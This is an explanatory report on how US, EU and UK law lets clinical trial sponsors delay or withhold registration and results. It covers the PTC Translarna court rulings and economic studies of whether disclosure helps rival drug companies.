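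The delay ends 30 days after any of three events: the FDA approves the new use, the FDA sends a letter that closes its review without approval, or the application has been withdrawn for 210 days without resubmission. A refusal therefore ends the delay for a new use but not for a new product. If none of these events happens, the results are due two years after the sponsor filed the certificate.

Congress also tried to stop companies from delaying only their bad results. A manufacturer that certifies one trial for a new use must certify every trial that its application for that use must include. It cannot post a favourable trial at 12 months and withhold an unfavourable one from the same application for another two years while doctors are free to prescribe the drug. Sponsors also can't combine the two kinds of certificate. If a trial studies two uses of an unapproved drug and the FDA approves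 one, the sponsor must submit the trial's results within 30 days and cannot file a second certificate for the other use.

### Extensions and waivers

A sponsor with another reason for being late can ask NIH for an extension "for good cause". It must ask before the results are due, explain its reasons in enough detail for NIH to judge them, and estimate when it will submit. If NIH agrees, it sets a new date. The law puts no outer limit on extensions, and a sponsor may request more than one for the same trial, including after a certificate has run out.

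Neither the Act nor the regulation defines good cause for an extension. According to the National Library of Medicine, NIH grants extensions only in limited circumstances. NIH's earlier guidance under the Act ruled out one common reason, waiting for a journal to publish the results. GSK's 2004 settlement with New York had allowed two extra months for that reason.

Even an unsuccessful request can gain a sponsor some time. If NIH refuses, the results are due on the original deadline or 30 days after the refusal, whichever is later. If the sponsor instead appeals within those 30 days and loses, it gets another 30 days. The regulation sets no deadline for NIH to answer.

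A waiver permanently removes the duty to report all of the results or specified parts of them. The sponsor must apply before the one-year deadline, describe "extraordinary circumstances", and explain why a waiver would be consistent with protecting public health or would serve national security. NIH marks the trial's public record to show what the department has waived, and within 30 days the department must explain its decision in writing to the responsible committees of Congress. A certificate requires no explanation, which makes sense because it only postpones disclosure, while a waiver can prevent it altogether.

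The department can also demand a trial's registration details and results if it decides that posting them is necessary to protect public health. This includes trials of approved products that finished up to ten years before the Act. The sponsor then has 30 days from the date in the demand to submit the information, but the Act lets it submit a delay certificate instead if the trial qualifies for one. A company seeking approval could therefore still postpone disclosure.

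### Device delayed posting

Medical devices range from heart valves to blood tests. The FDA approves some after a full review and clears others by a shorter route. Device sponsors must submit their registrations within the same 21 days as drug sponsors. But if the FDA has never approved or cleared the device, the Act forbids NIH to publish the registration until it does, and NIH then has 30 days to post it. The sponsor does not have to apply for this delay or show any risk of harm. The Act set no outer limit, so the registration of a device that failed could stay unpublished forever. With this delay, NIH holds the information while it is unpublished, which makes delayed posting for devices the closest thing in US law to escrow.

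Congress did not explain in the Act why devices got a rule that drugs did not. In the preamble, the National Institutes of Health acknowledged only that the delay may protect manufacturers' commercial interests. Being new to compulsory registration probably helped the device makers. The 1997 registration law covered only drugs, so drug companies had been filing public entries for seven years when Congress wrote the new Act.

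A registry entry also arguably reveals more about a device than about a drug. A drug's entry can use a company code if the compound has no generic name, and a rival can't make a compound from its code. But a sponsor may have to reveal the idea behind a new device to distinguish it from others. This argument is weaker for devices that differ little from those already on sale. The law already exempts small feasibility trials and prototype tests altogether, so the earliest designs don't have to be registered.

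The 2016 rule weakened the ban on posting registrations for unapproved devices but left it in place. Once the department decided to require results for unapproved products, NIH would be publishing results for device trials whose registrations it had to keep secret. Readers would struggle to interpret those results without knowing which device the researchers tested or on whom. The department therefore classed descriptive details, such as the title, condition, device, outcomes and locations, as part of the results for these trials, and NIH publishes them together. Some commenters argued that the ban on posting registrations also ruled out posting results. The department replied that a separate clause of the Act expressly let it require results for devices that the FDA had not approved or cleared.

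As a result, the details of a failed device's trial should now become public within about three years of the primary completion date, unless NIH grants an extension or the department grants a waiver. For a long trial, that may still be many years after the first participant joined.

Some device sponsors did not want the delay, because a public entry helps them recruit patients and journal editors will not accept a registration that the public cannot read. The Act left little room for exceptions, since it said that NIH "shall" make sure that the information did not appear before approval. Commenters pointed out that courts let people give up a legal protection that exists for their own benefit, as long as this does not defeat the law's public purpose. The department agreed. It also relied on its power to change the registration requirements if the change "improves and does not reduce" the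 information available.

Since January 2017, a device sponsor starting a trial has been able to authorise early posting in the registration form, and NIH then publishes the entry as soon as practicable. Some commenters had opposed the delay, but the department could not remove it by regulation because Congress had written it into the Act. Each sponsor still decides whether to authorise early posting, so a company that wants neither journal articles nor public help with recruitment has little reason to do so.

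The table compares the five delays.

| Delay | What the sponsor must show | What ends it early | Outer limit | Does NIH hold the information meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, new product | It is continuing development and may seek approval | 30 days after approval, or after 210 days without resubmitting a withdrawn application | Two years from the certificate | No |
| Certificate, new use | It makes the product and has applied for the new use, or will within a year | As above, and 30 days after the FDA ends its review without approval | Two years from the certificate | No |
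| Good-cause extension | Reasons, and an estimated date | Nothing in the rule | The date NIH sets; further requests possible | No |
| Waiver | Extraordinary circumstances, and consistency with public health or national security | Nothing in the rule | Permanent | No |
| Device delayed posting | Nothing | Approval or clearance; the sponsor's consent; publication of the results | None in the Act | Yes |

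### One trial through the calendar

Suppose a company enrols the first participant in a phase 3 trial of a new heart drug on 2 March 2026. It collects the last data for the primary outcome on 15 June 2028, and the FDA approves the drug on 10 March 2030. The table gives the latest lawful dates if the company files no certificate, if it files one on 1 June 2029, and if it files one that day but the product is a new heart device.

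| Step | Drug, no certificate | Drug, with certificate | Device, with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company submits registration | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| NIH posts registration | 22 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 9 April 2030 |
| Company submits results | 15 June 2029 | 9 April 2030 | 9 April 2030 |
| NIH posts results | 15 July 2029 | 9 May 2030 | 9 May 2030 |

Without a certificate, doctors can read the drug's results almost eight months before they can prescribe it. If the company has a certificate, doctors may be prescribing the drug for up to 60 days before its results appear in the registry, because the company has 30 days after approval to submit them and NIH has another 30 to post them.

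If the FDA never approves the drug, the certificate lasts two years, and the company must submit the results by 1 June 2031. Filing two weeks before the deadline shortened the delay by two weeks. Had the company filed on 1 July 2028, just after the last data came in, the results would have been due on 1 July 2030, eleven months sooner. A sponsor that wants the longest delay therefore has reason to file on the last day.

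If instead the company applies for approval, withdraws the application on 1 February 2030 and does not resubmit it, the 210 days end on 30 August. The results are then due on 29 September 2030.

The certificate matters more for the device, because it also determines when the public learns that the trial took place. Without a certificate, NIH would publish the results and the descriptive details together by 15 July 2029, more than three years after the first participant enrolled and before the device was approved. With a certificate and no approval, nothing would have to appear until 1 July 2031, over five years after enrolment began. The drug trial was public within about seven weeks, and the device trial could have been public at about the same time if the company had authorised early posting.

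### The dispute over results for unapproved products

The Act required the department to decide whether sponsors must submit results for products that the FDA had not approved. The department proposed requiring these results, and most of the arguments about commercial harm concerned that proposal. The department received nearly 900 comments on the whole rule. About 60 per cent were almost identical messages supporting trial transparency, and roughly 100 addressed specific proposals.

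Supporters argued mainly that disclosure would protect trial volunteers. The ethics boards that review a trial can already see the sponsor's unpublished data, but not another company's failure with a similar compound. Some supporters also expected savings from fewer duplicate trials.

Opponents argued, as companies had in 2005, that disclosure during development would discourage investment and do little for the public. This argument leaves out the participants in later trials, who use an unapproved product before the public does. The department based much of its answer on these participants, though it also accepted that readers could misinterpret the results of a single trial. It promised to add explanations and links to other evidence in the registry, and warned companies that the rule did not permit them to use posted results to promote unapproved products.

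Several commenters argued that disclosure would be illegal because results could contain trade secrets. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. The department cited *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that a valid regulation requiring disclosure counts as legal authorisation. It also noted that the FDA's confidentiality rules apply to the FDA's records, whereas sponsors send registry information to NIH.

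One commenter argued that forced disclosure would breach the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court had accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Whether a regulation takes property depends on three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): how much it costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of government action it is.

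The department argued that drug and device makers could not reasonably expect secrecy because they worked in a heavily regulated field, the public had debated trial disclosure for years, and the 2014 proposal had warned them. The last point is weak on its own, since a government could defeat any expectation of secrecy by proposing to end it. The department's argument that the warning dated from 2007, when Congress told it to decide this question, is stronger. The department addressed the kind of government action by citing the benefits to public health.

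In response to concerns about competitive harm, the department said that no commenter had identified specific information that would be valuable to competitors. The WHO had received no such examples ten years earlier either. A company might hesitate to describe a secret in a public comment, but it could have named the kind of result that would help a rival, or a past case in which one had, without revealing the secret. The department also doubted that summary results could contain trade secrets, since they report averages and totals for groups of participants. Its answer does not address the possibility that the totals themselves are valuable. A rival developing a similar compound would want to know whether the leading company's drug worked and by how much.

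Commenters said that the permitted delay was too short, given how long drugs take to develop. The department replied that almost three years after the primary completion date was enough time for a sponsor to decide on its next step and get well ahead of rivals. By then, it added, a company still developing a drug would probably have registered its next trial, so rivals would already know that it was continuing. The department concluded that any remaining disadvantage was "limited and, in any case, outweighed by the public health benefits".

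This reasoning works better for drugs than for devices. A device company's next trial would be hidden too, so the posted results might be how rivals first learned that the product existed. Even for drugs, registering a new trial shows only that the company thinks its drug is worth pursuing, whereas the results show how well it performed. If a phase 3 programme lasts six years, as in the Eli Lilly example from 2005, the phase 2 results will normally appear before it ends, and a competitor could use them to decide whether to continue with its own compound. But the competitor would be years behind the leader, and it might also learn of a danger in time to protect its own participants.

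Some commenters wanted results required only for products that the sponsor had declared abandoned, which would have removed most of the competitive harm. Others wanted abandoned products exempted. The department rejected the first idea because only the sponsor knows when it has abandoned a product, and companies often suspend a product, sell it or return to it later. A sponsor could have described a failed drug as suspended for years. Exempting abandoned products would have hidden the failures that supporters of disclosure most wanted to see.

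The department also refused to let sponsors report only their main outcomes or black out parts of the results before approval, because the law was meant to prevent selective reporting. It allowed redaction only in the protocol and statistical analysis plan, from which sponsors may remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information before submission, unless the rule separately requires the same information. Sponsors make these redactions themselves, and the regulation does not require them to give reasons.

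## How has Europe tested companies' claims of commercial harm?

A US delay certificate requires no proof that disclosure would harm the sponsor. In the European Union, companies' claims of harm have come up both in the rules for the public trials database, which must settle in advance what sponsors may withhold, and in outsiders' requests for particular reports, which the companies that wrote them may have to defend in court as secret.

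### Public unless there is a reason

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), created a database maintained by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which also assesses applications to sell medicines throughout the EU. Article 81(4) makes the database public by default. It allows confidentiality only to protect personal data, commercially confidential information, or national authorities' exchanges while they assess an application, or to let those authorities supervise trials effectively. Under Article 81(5), nothing from a sponsor's application may be published before the authorities have decided on the trial, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

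Anyone applying the commercial ground for secrecy must consider whether the drug is already authorised for sale, so secrecy is easier to justify for an experimental drug than for one that doctors prescribe. An overriding public interest can also defeat this ground, though EMA reserves that for exceptional cases.

Article 81 does not define commercially confidential information or set a date when it stops being confidential. In joint guidance, EMA and the national agencies defined it as any information that is not public and whose disclosure may undermine the owner's economic interest or competitive position. The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two main courts, quoted this definition in a drug company's case. A sponsor could fit most unpublished facts about an experimental drug into the definition, so much depended on how EMA applied it.

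### The deferral of up to seven years

EMA set the practical rules in 2015, in an appendix to the database's specifications, according to Allen & Overy's *Updated transparency rules for EU clinical trials* (2023). The database, called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), opened on 31 January 2022. It published almost all of a sponsor's application, leaving out documents on the drug's quality, the financial arrangements and some information about supervision, according to EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023).

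Sponsors could publish a document on time and redact the passages they wanted to protect. They uploaded a full version for the authorities and a redacted one for the public. EMA had created the two-version system to protect personal data, but sponsors also used it to protect commercial secrets.

The alternative was a deferral, which delayed publication of the whole document. The longest deferral a sponsor could request depended on the trial's category, because EMA accepted that trials at different stages contain different secrets. Category 1 covered phase 1 trials and trials that test whether a copy of a drug behaves like the original. Category 2 covered phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Category 3 covered phase 4 trials and others that add little to a patient's ordinary treatment.

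A deferral lasted a set number of years after the trial ended in the EU, or until the sponsor submitted its summary of results or clinical study report, if that came sooner. For certain types of trial, the sponsor could withhold key documents, including the protocol, for up to seven years. The public might first read the protocol of a trial that ran from 2022 to 2026 in 2033, if it had the longest deferral. A US sponsor that relies on a delay certificate must post the protocol with the results, within about three years of primary completion.

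EMA set the maximum period of secrecy by trial category, so a phase 2 trial of an entirely new kind of drug had the same limit as a phase 2 trial of the tenth drug in its class. The limits reflected how long secrecy was plausibly justified for each category, not whether a given sponsor had anything to lose from disclosure.

### Why EMA removed it

Deferrals were in use for less than two and a half years. EMA reported that they were complex to manage and keep secure, and that users were unsure how the system behaved when a deferral was in place. Sponsors also had to prepare many documents for publication, including optional attachments that repeated information they had already entered in the database.

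Users raised these complaints in a survey that began in 2022, and the European Commission, EMA and the heads of the national agencies agreed that the rules had to change. EMA then held a public consultation from 3 May to 28 June 2023, which drew 204 responses from sponsors, contract research companies, universities, regulators, ethics committees, health professionals and patient organisations.

Respondents wanted the database to publish trial designs, product details, essential documents and results. They also asked EMA to consider keeping deferrals for sponsors with a large number of documents to publish, because relying on redaction alone would be too burdensome. In 2005 companies had defended delay by saying rivals might copy them. This request was instead about the work of redacting hundreds of pages, which a sponsor can postpone by deferring publication of all the documents.

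EMA responded to the complaint about workload by publishing fewer documents. Its board adopted the new rules on 5 October 2023. In its announcement, *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)*, EMA said the rules would benefit both patients, who would get early access to the information they had flagged as most relevant, and sponsors, who would have a simpler system. The rules took effect on 18 June 2024, together with a new public website.

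EMA's stated reasons for the removal were complexity, data security and workload. It did not find that sponsors had exaggerated their claims of commercial harm, and it continued to protect commercially confidential information, in some cases automatically.

### What replaced it

The table shows when the public now sees the main facts about a trial. The registry entry consists of the fields the sponsor fills in, such as the title, outcomes and product. The first decision by any country where the trial will run triggers publication.

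| Trial | Registry entry | Protocol | Summary of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 and similar, adults only | Basic facts at the first decision; the rest 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Phase 1 and similar, involving children or part of a paediatric plan | At the first decision, except dose and length of treatment | With the summary of results | When submitted |
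| Combined phase 1 and 2 | At the first decision, except dose and length of treatment | At the first decision | When submitted |
| Other phase 2, phase 3 and phase 4 | At the first decision | At the first decision | When submitted |

For phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the protocol now becomes public when the first country decides on the trial, whereas sponsors could previously defer publication for years. Sponsors can redact the protocol but not the fields of the registry entry, so the primary outcome and the details of the drug, two of the five disputed items, are public from the start.

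For adult phase 1 trials, Europe instead set a fixed disclosure delay, which sponsors get without having to ask or give a reason. At the outset the public learns the lay title, the trial's identifiers, the disease, the participants' age and sex, the sponsor and the trial sites. EMA's list of these early facts includes none of the disputed items, so the entry looks much like Krleža-Jerić's imaginary breast cancer record. EMA nonetheless states that its database satisfies the WHO's data requirements.

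The database also publishes fewer documents than before. For a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, it publishes the protocol, the information given to patients, the recruitment arrangements, the official product summary if there is one, and the results. It no longer publishes the investigator's brochure, which collects what the sponsor knows about the drug for the doctors who will give it. It never publishes the authorities' assessment reports, their questions to sponsors or the sponsors' answers. Patients may not miss these documents, but a researcher who wants to know why regulators accepted a weak trial design would.

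According to EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024), the new website shows the registry entry but not the documents for applications that sponsors submitted before 18 June 2024, even if the documents were never deferred or were already public. The protocol appears only if the sponsor later applies to make a substantial change to the trial. EMA reasoned that this gives the sponsor a chance to replace the document with a redacted one. A sponsor that deferred its protocol in 2022, on the understanding that it would eventually become public, may now never have to publish it.

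### Dose, and the limits of redaction

In the registry entry, EMA made one exception that resembles BIO's 2005 argument about patents. For phase 1 trials involving children and for combined phase 1 and 2 trials, it withholds the daily and maximum dose, the length of treatment and, under the 2023 rules, the strength of the product. It classed these details as commercially confidential because publishing them would affect the sponsor's competitive position, "including in respect of patent applications". EMA applied this reasoning to every such trial without asking any sponsor to show that it planned to patent a dose.

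By 20 June 2024, two days after the rules took effect, EMA had gone further and suspended publication of the fields for the strength of the product and of the active substance. It called the suspension temporary and promised more information, but gave no reason or end date. The fields for dose and length of treatment kept their 30-month delay.

Readers can see a redacted protocol at once, instead of waiting years for a complete one under deferral, but the rules set no date for restoring the missing passages. EMA noted that heavily redacted documents are of limited use to patients and others. Whether the new system serves readers better than the old one therefore depends on how much sponsors black out, and EMA's 2023 rules and 2024 talk contain no figures on that. The unredacted fields limit the loss, since a sponsor that blacks out half its protocol has still disclosed what it will measure.

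Anyone can still use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, to ask EMA for a document that the database does not publish. Under that law, companies have had to argue their claims of harm separately for each report.

### The Translarna report

PTC Therapeutics developed Translarna, a drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. In January 2014 EMA's expert committee advised against approval because the drug's benefits did not clearly outweigh its risks. After PTC asked it to reconsider, the committee recommended a conditional authorisation, which is available when a serious disease lacks treatments and the data are still incomplete. PTC received it in July 2014.

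A year later another drug company asked EMA for the clinical study report of the phase 2 trial that had been the main evidence for approval. Such a report is the sponsor's full account of a trial and often runs to thousands of pages. EMA consulted PTC, which replied that the whole report was confidential. EMA rejected that claim, and PTC then refused to mark particular passages for redaction.

EMA then made its own redactions, removing batch numbers, materials and equipment, exploratory tests, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, dates that could identify patients, and discussions with the FDA about the trial's design. In November 2015 it decided to release the rest. PTC sued, and in July 2016 the General Court's president suspended the release until the court could rule, which it did in February 2018.

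PTC's broadest argument was that a clinical study report should be presumed confidential. EU courts had accepted such presumptions for other documents, such as the files of cartel investigations, but those proceedings were still open and the laws governing them restricted who could see the files. EMA had closed the Translarna procedure a year before the request, and the General Court found no comparable restriction in EU medicines law. PTC also pointed to the heavy work of redacting line by line, but the court replied that administrative work is not a valid ground for refusing access. EMA's 2023 rules shortened the list of published documents, partly to spare sponsors that work, though members of the public can still request the documents left out.

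PTC then argued that this particular report was entirely confidential because disclosing it would give rivals a "road map" to their own approval. The court disagreed because PTC had not shown that anything in its models, tests or methods was new. The trial followed published guidelines and relied on knowledge of recruitment, outcomes and statistics that was widely available to scientists. The report did not reveal how to make the drug, and a rival that read it would still have to develop its own medicine and run its own trials.

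PTC also argued that "the whole is more than the sum of its parts", so even public facts became valuable when assembled in one report. The court found this claim too vague but did not reject the idea outright. Mills & Reeve's *Three rulings confirm EU regulator’s approach* suggests that PTC might have succeeded by showing that its own compilation and assessment of public data added something, such as new scientific conclusions, that gave it an advantage over competitors.

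PTC's best argument concerned countries outside the EU. Translarna had ten years of market exclusivity in the EU as a drug for a rare disease, which largely barred similar products there. But PTC argued that some other countries let a company win approval by relying on published data from someone else's trial. *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in 'landmark rulings'* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2018) reports that PTC repeated after the ruling that competitors could use the documents to get competing versions approved abroad. This is a concrete way disclosure could cause harm, and EU exclusivity does not prevent it. However, the General Court found that PTC had offered no specific argument that the danger in any such country was real. PTC could have started by naming a country and explaining its approval rules. The court also doubted that the released parts would be enough to win approval anywhere,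 since details such as the method for measuring the drug's concentration remained secret.

### How specific a claim of harm must be

PTC appealed, and so did MSD Animal Health and Intervet, which had lost a parallel case over toxicology reports for a veterinary medicine. In September 2019 Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended setting aside the PTC judgment and sending the case back. His opinion surprised many observers (Bore 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). Such opinions don't bind the court, and on 22 January 2020 it dismissed both appeals.

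The ruling was less sweeping on the presumption of confidentiality than its reputation suggests. According to *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an EU agency may presume that some categories of document are confidential, but it can always examine the document itself instead, as EMA had done. Companies therefore cannot force EMA to treat whole reports as secret.

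Under the judgment, a company that wants EMA to withhold information must identify the specific passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and how disclosure would "concretely and reasonably foreseeably" damage its commercial interests. A general warning about misuse is not enough. The company must provide this explanation before EMA decides, because the courts judge the decision on what EMA knew at the time. PTC and MSD produced witness statements after EMA's decisions, which was too late for them to be considered.

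The size of the damage matters much less than how precisely a company describes it. The General Court had written of disclosure that would "seriously undermine" a company's interests, but Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020) points to a remark by the Court of Justice, not essential to its decision, that the harm need not be serious. So a company can protect a minor secret if it describes the secret and the damage precisely, but a general warning of ruin fails. This is a sensible test for a regulator, because an expert at EMA can judge whether an assay is new and whether a rival could use it, but nobody there can estimate what a leaked assay is worth.

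The companies' 2005 claim about the five disputed items would also have failed this test because it included no example, and no one would have had to decide whether the harm was real.

Transparency campaigners were relieved. Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, wrote in *A busy week at the Court of Justice* that Hogan's opinion could have undone years of work to open up trial data. Eucope, a European association of drug companies, had intervened on PTC's side in the lower court.

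*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (Stockebrandt, 2020), written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argued that the judgment put a disproportionate "duty of disclosure" on companies. It said they have to tell EMA a lot about their data to keep it secret, and that short deadlines force them to sort through everything in advance. It also noted that drug companies made about 47 per cent of the 822 requests for EMA documents in 2018. That figure is the best evidence in the dispute that rivals want one another's files, but it doesn't show that they gained anything from them, and some may have asked out of routine caution.

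Stockebrandt's complaint about time has some merit. EMA told PTC about the request on 13 October 2015, and PTC, even with an extension, sent its first reply on 30 October. But PTC lost because it declined on principle to identify sensitive passages when EMA invited it to, not because it was short of time. It declined because marking some pages would have meant conceding the others. A company that expects to sell a drug in Europe also knows from the day it applies that somebody may ask for the file. Identifying the secrets at that point is tedious, but only the company can do it.

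Both judgments concerned documents about medicines that already had approval, which limits how far they apply to the timing dispute. Article 81(4) expressly makes approval relevant, and a court might be more sympathetic to a company whose drug was two years from market. EMA's joint guidance also allows redaction in exceptional cases where a trial used an innovative design or analytical method. That would help a company with a new way of measuring a disease, if it could explain what was new.

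### The UK rules of April 2026

The United Kingdom had left the EU before the Clinical Trials Regulation took effect, and wrote its own rules. Registration had been a condition of ethics committee approval, due within six weeks of recruiting the first participant. The law has required it since 28 April 2026. *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026) lists the duties on sponsors. They must register a trial before the first participant consents or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner, publish a summary of results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end, and offer participants a summary they can understand.

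The 90-day limit applies to sponsors that win approval and then delay recruitment. Registering in the EU database does not meet the requirement, because the public cannot use it to find trials taking place in the UK, according to the Health Research Authority's *Registering a clinical trial*. Failing to register or to publish results is an offence, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, can refuse to approve new trials by a sponsor that has not corrected such a failure.

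The law allows long delays for early trials. If a phase 1 trial involves only healthy volunteers, its sponsor automatically gets 30 months from the trial's end to register it in full and publish results. The sponsor must still put a minimal record in a public registry by the ordinary deadline, so the trial's existence is not secret, and must take extra steps to make the trial as transparent as possible in the meantime. Sponsors of other trials can ask for a deferral of up to 30 months on commercial grounds, though the HRA expects such requests only for early-phase trials.

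After that, a phase 1 sponsor can apply for another 60 months, and then for 30 more, up to ten years from the trial's end. According to HRA's *Deferrals in phase 1 trials*, the agency will normally grant the final extension to a sponsor that cites commercial confidentiality, except in exceptional circumstances, such as when summary results are already public. The HRA does not expect extensions beyond the first 30 months to cover registration. Permanent waivers are available for reasons such as national security, but not to protect commercial secrets.

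PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical trial data, told the HRA that it had no objection to the automatic deferral but would prefer that no data on healthy-volunteer studies appear at all, not even the minimal record. Without that record, other researchers would have no way to know that a compound had been given to people.

The UK reverses the European court's test when it handles the last extension. EMA releases a document unless the company explains how disclosure would harm it, whereas the HRA will normally give a phase 1 sponsor two and a half more years if it asks on commercial grounds. The sponsor's claim might well be true, since a phase 1 compound is years from the market and the first company to disclose it may gain nothing from doing so. But normally granting these requests gives the HRA no way to tell sponsors with real secrets from those that ask out of habit.

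Suppose a phase 1 trial in healthy adults ends everywhere on 1 June 2027. If it ran only in the UK and the HRA granted every extension, its results could stay unpublished until 1 June 2037. If it also had a site in the EU, EMA would publish the results on 1 December 2029, and the sponsor would lose its best argument for keeping them out of the UK registry.

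## Did early disclosure help rivals or hurt innovation?

The European courts rejected companies' claims because the companies had not explained how disclosure would harm them. The rulings leave open whether trial disclosure usually helps rivals. Economists have studied this by following thousands of drug projects and recording how companies react to one another's trials.

Rivals might use disclosed information to copy a promising approach, as companies warned in 2005, or to drop one that has failed elsewhere. Companies might also invest less, or more slowly, because they know disclosure is coming. Most of the studies measure reactions to trial results, while the 2005 dispute was about registration, which shows rivals what a company is testing but not whether it worked.

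### When a rival's drug fails

A rival's failed trial leaves a company with one fewer competitor, but if the rival's drug acted in the same way, the company's own drug now looks less likely to succeed. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) measured which effect is stronger by comparing how often companies ended their own drug projects with and without news that a competitor had given up. It covered projects from 1997 to 2014, concentrating on those in phase 2.

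| The rival's failed project | Effect on the chance that a company ends its own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubles |
| Different disease, same technology | Rises by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

Companies reacted mainly to the evidence about the technology. Losing a competitor encouraged them to continue only where there were few competitors to begin with. If companies had not learned from the evidence, they would have needed volunteers for more phase 2 testing. Krieger estimated the extra testing at 1,683 quarters in total, an increase of 3.7 per cent, at a cost of over two billion dollars.

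Two similar drugs can fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by examining projects less likely to have ended for reasons of their own, and the pattern held. His study did not test a disclosure rule, though. Much of the period he studied came before the 2007 Act, so companies were already hearing about rivals' failures from other sources.

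A company whose drug has failed loses an advantage when others find out, because its rivals stop wasting money on the same idea. But this is hard to defend as a reason for secrecy, since the rivals' trials would give people a drug that another company has reason to think will not work.

### The 2007 Act as an experiment

In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Hsu, Lee and colleagues used the 2007 Act as a natural experiment, comparing companies it affected more with those it affected less. They followed 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012, excluding phase 1 trials. They counted a project as suspended if the company said so, or if there had been no news of it for four or five years, depending on the project's phase.

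Companies suspended about 11 per cent of projects a year. After the Act the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher, adjusting for factors such as a project's age and the number of competitors. Other events after 2007, including a financial crisis, could also have raised the rate, so the researchers compared diseases as well. They reasoned that the Act would have the least effect on diseases where academics ran many of the trials, because academics were already registering their trials under the journal editors' 2004 policy.

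Suspensions rose more in diseases where companies ran a larger share of the trials. A difference of 20 percentage points in that share was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in the yearly suspension rate and with 6.5 per cent fewer new phase 2 and phase 3 projects. These effects are modest. Even if companies ran every trial in one disease and none in another, the suspension rates would differ by 2.7 points, a little over half of the total rise.

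Before the Act, companies were less likely to suspend a project in the year after rivals working on the same disease had suspended theirs. After the Act, that relationship weakened and then reversed, which Hsu and colleagues interpret as companies learning from the details of failures. The change was concentrated among companies with weaker development records, which reacted mainly to the failures of companies with stronger ones. Companies short of money also reacted more.

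The researchers write that the Act forced companies to disclose the details of unsuccessful trials, but it didn't require results for drugs that the FDA never approved, which account for most failures. That requirement came only with the 2016 rule. The journal editors had also required registration, not results, so academic trials were less open before 2007 than the researchers assume in their comparison. For unapproved drugs, the Act's most immediate change was wider registration. A registry entry can show that a rival has stopped a trial early, so registration may explain some of the effect, but the study can't separate it from results posting.

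Hsu and colleagues also examined whether patients benefited. Drugs whose development began after the Act drew fewer reports of serious side effects, and companies' spending followed their investment opportunities more closely. But the number of active projects grew more slowly. The researchers estimated that if the diseases with slow growth had received as much investment as the others, people would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of healthy life. However, they also found an 8.76 per cent reduction in lost health among diseases where serious side effects had grown least. Both estimates compare groups of diseases that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not account for drug prices.

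### When a rival's drug works

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that companies follow one another's successes. They used two commercial databases covering drugs in trials between 2010 and 2019. For each drug, they counted the reported successes and failures of other companies' drugs with the same mechanism of action (the way a drug produces its effect). They then checked whether the drug's own developer later started a trial.

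A typical increase (one standard deviation) in phase 2 successes among drugs with the same mechanism raised the monthly chance of a new phase 2 trial by 1.65 percentage points. A similar increase in failures lowered it by 1.17 points. Companies started about one phase 2 trial a month for every hundred drugs, so both effects are large by comparison.

Among drugs treating the same kind of disease, the pattern was reversed. Companies were less likely to start a new trial after a rival succeeded and more likely to after a rival failed, apparently because they saw a rival's success as a sign of a smaller market.

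This is the rival that Eli Lilly's Alan Breier described in 2005, a company that already has a similar compound and sees the leader's approach working. Cunningham and colleagues measured whether such companies start trials, but not whether any of them overtook the leader or took sales from it, which competitive harm would require. A scientific advance could also have led to both the leader's success and its rivals' new trials.

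Hsu and colleagues found no clear reaction to rivals' successes after the 2007 Act. They attribute this partly to the rarity of successes and partly to the exclusive rights the FDA grants, which last at least five years from approval. The second explanation is weak, since those rights keep out cheap copies of a drug but do not stop a rival from testing a different compound that works in the same way. The one sign of competition they found was that, after the Act, companies were more likely to suspend a project when a rival with a weaker record moved on to the next phase, which benefits the rival that disclosed.

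### Waiting for other companies' results

A company that never copies its rivals may still change its plans because it expects to see their results. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two companies and two periods. Each company can run a trial immediately or wait to see the other's result. A company's incentive to wait depends on how similar the two drugs are and how likely the other company is to disclose its result.

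Suppose a company's trial costs $100 million, has a 30 per cent chance of success and earns $500 million if it succeeds. Running it now is worth $50 million on average (0.3 × 500 − 100). Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's drug and a rival's similar drug must succeed or fail together, and that otherwise the two outcomes are independent. If the rival succeeds, the company's chance of success rises to 65 per cent and its trial is worth $225 million on average. If the rival fails, the company's chance falls to 15 per cent, and it cancels the trial because it would lose $25 million on average.

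A company that waits and is sure to see the rival's result can therefore expect 0.3 × 225, or $67.5 million. If a period's delay reduces the value by 10 per cent, waiting is worth about $61 million, compared with $50 million for starting now. If the rival discloses nothing, the company that waits has only its original opportunity, now worth $45 million, so it should have started immediately. With these numbers, waiting is better once the chance of seeing the rival's result exceeds about 32 per cent.

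Both companies may reason this way, and each would prefer the other to go first, so both may delay. The model produces a similar delay when one drug's results reveal nothing about the other but the market has room for only one, because a company may wait to learn whether its rival has already succeeded.

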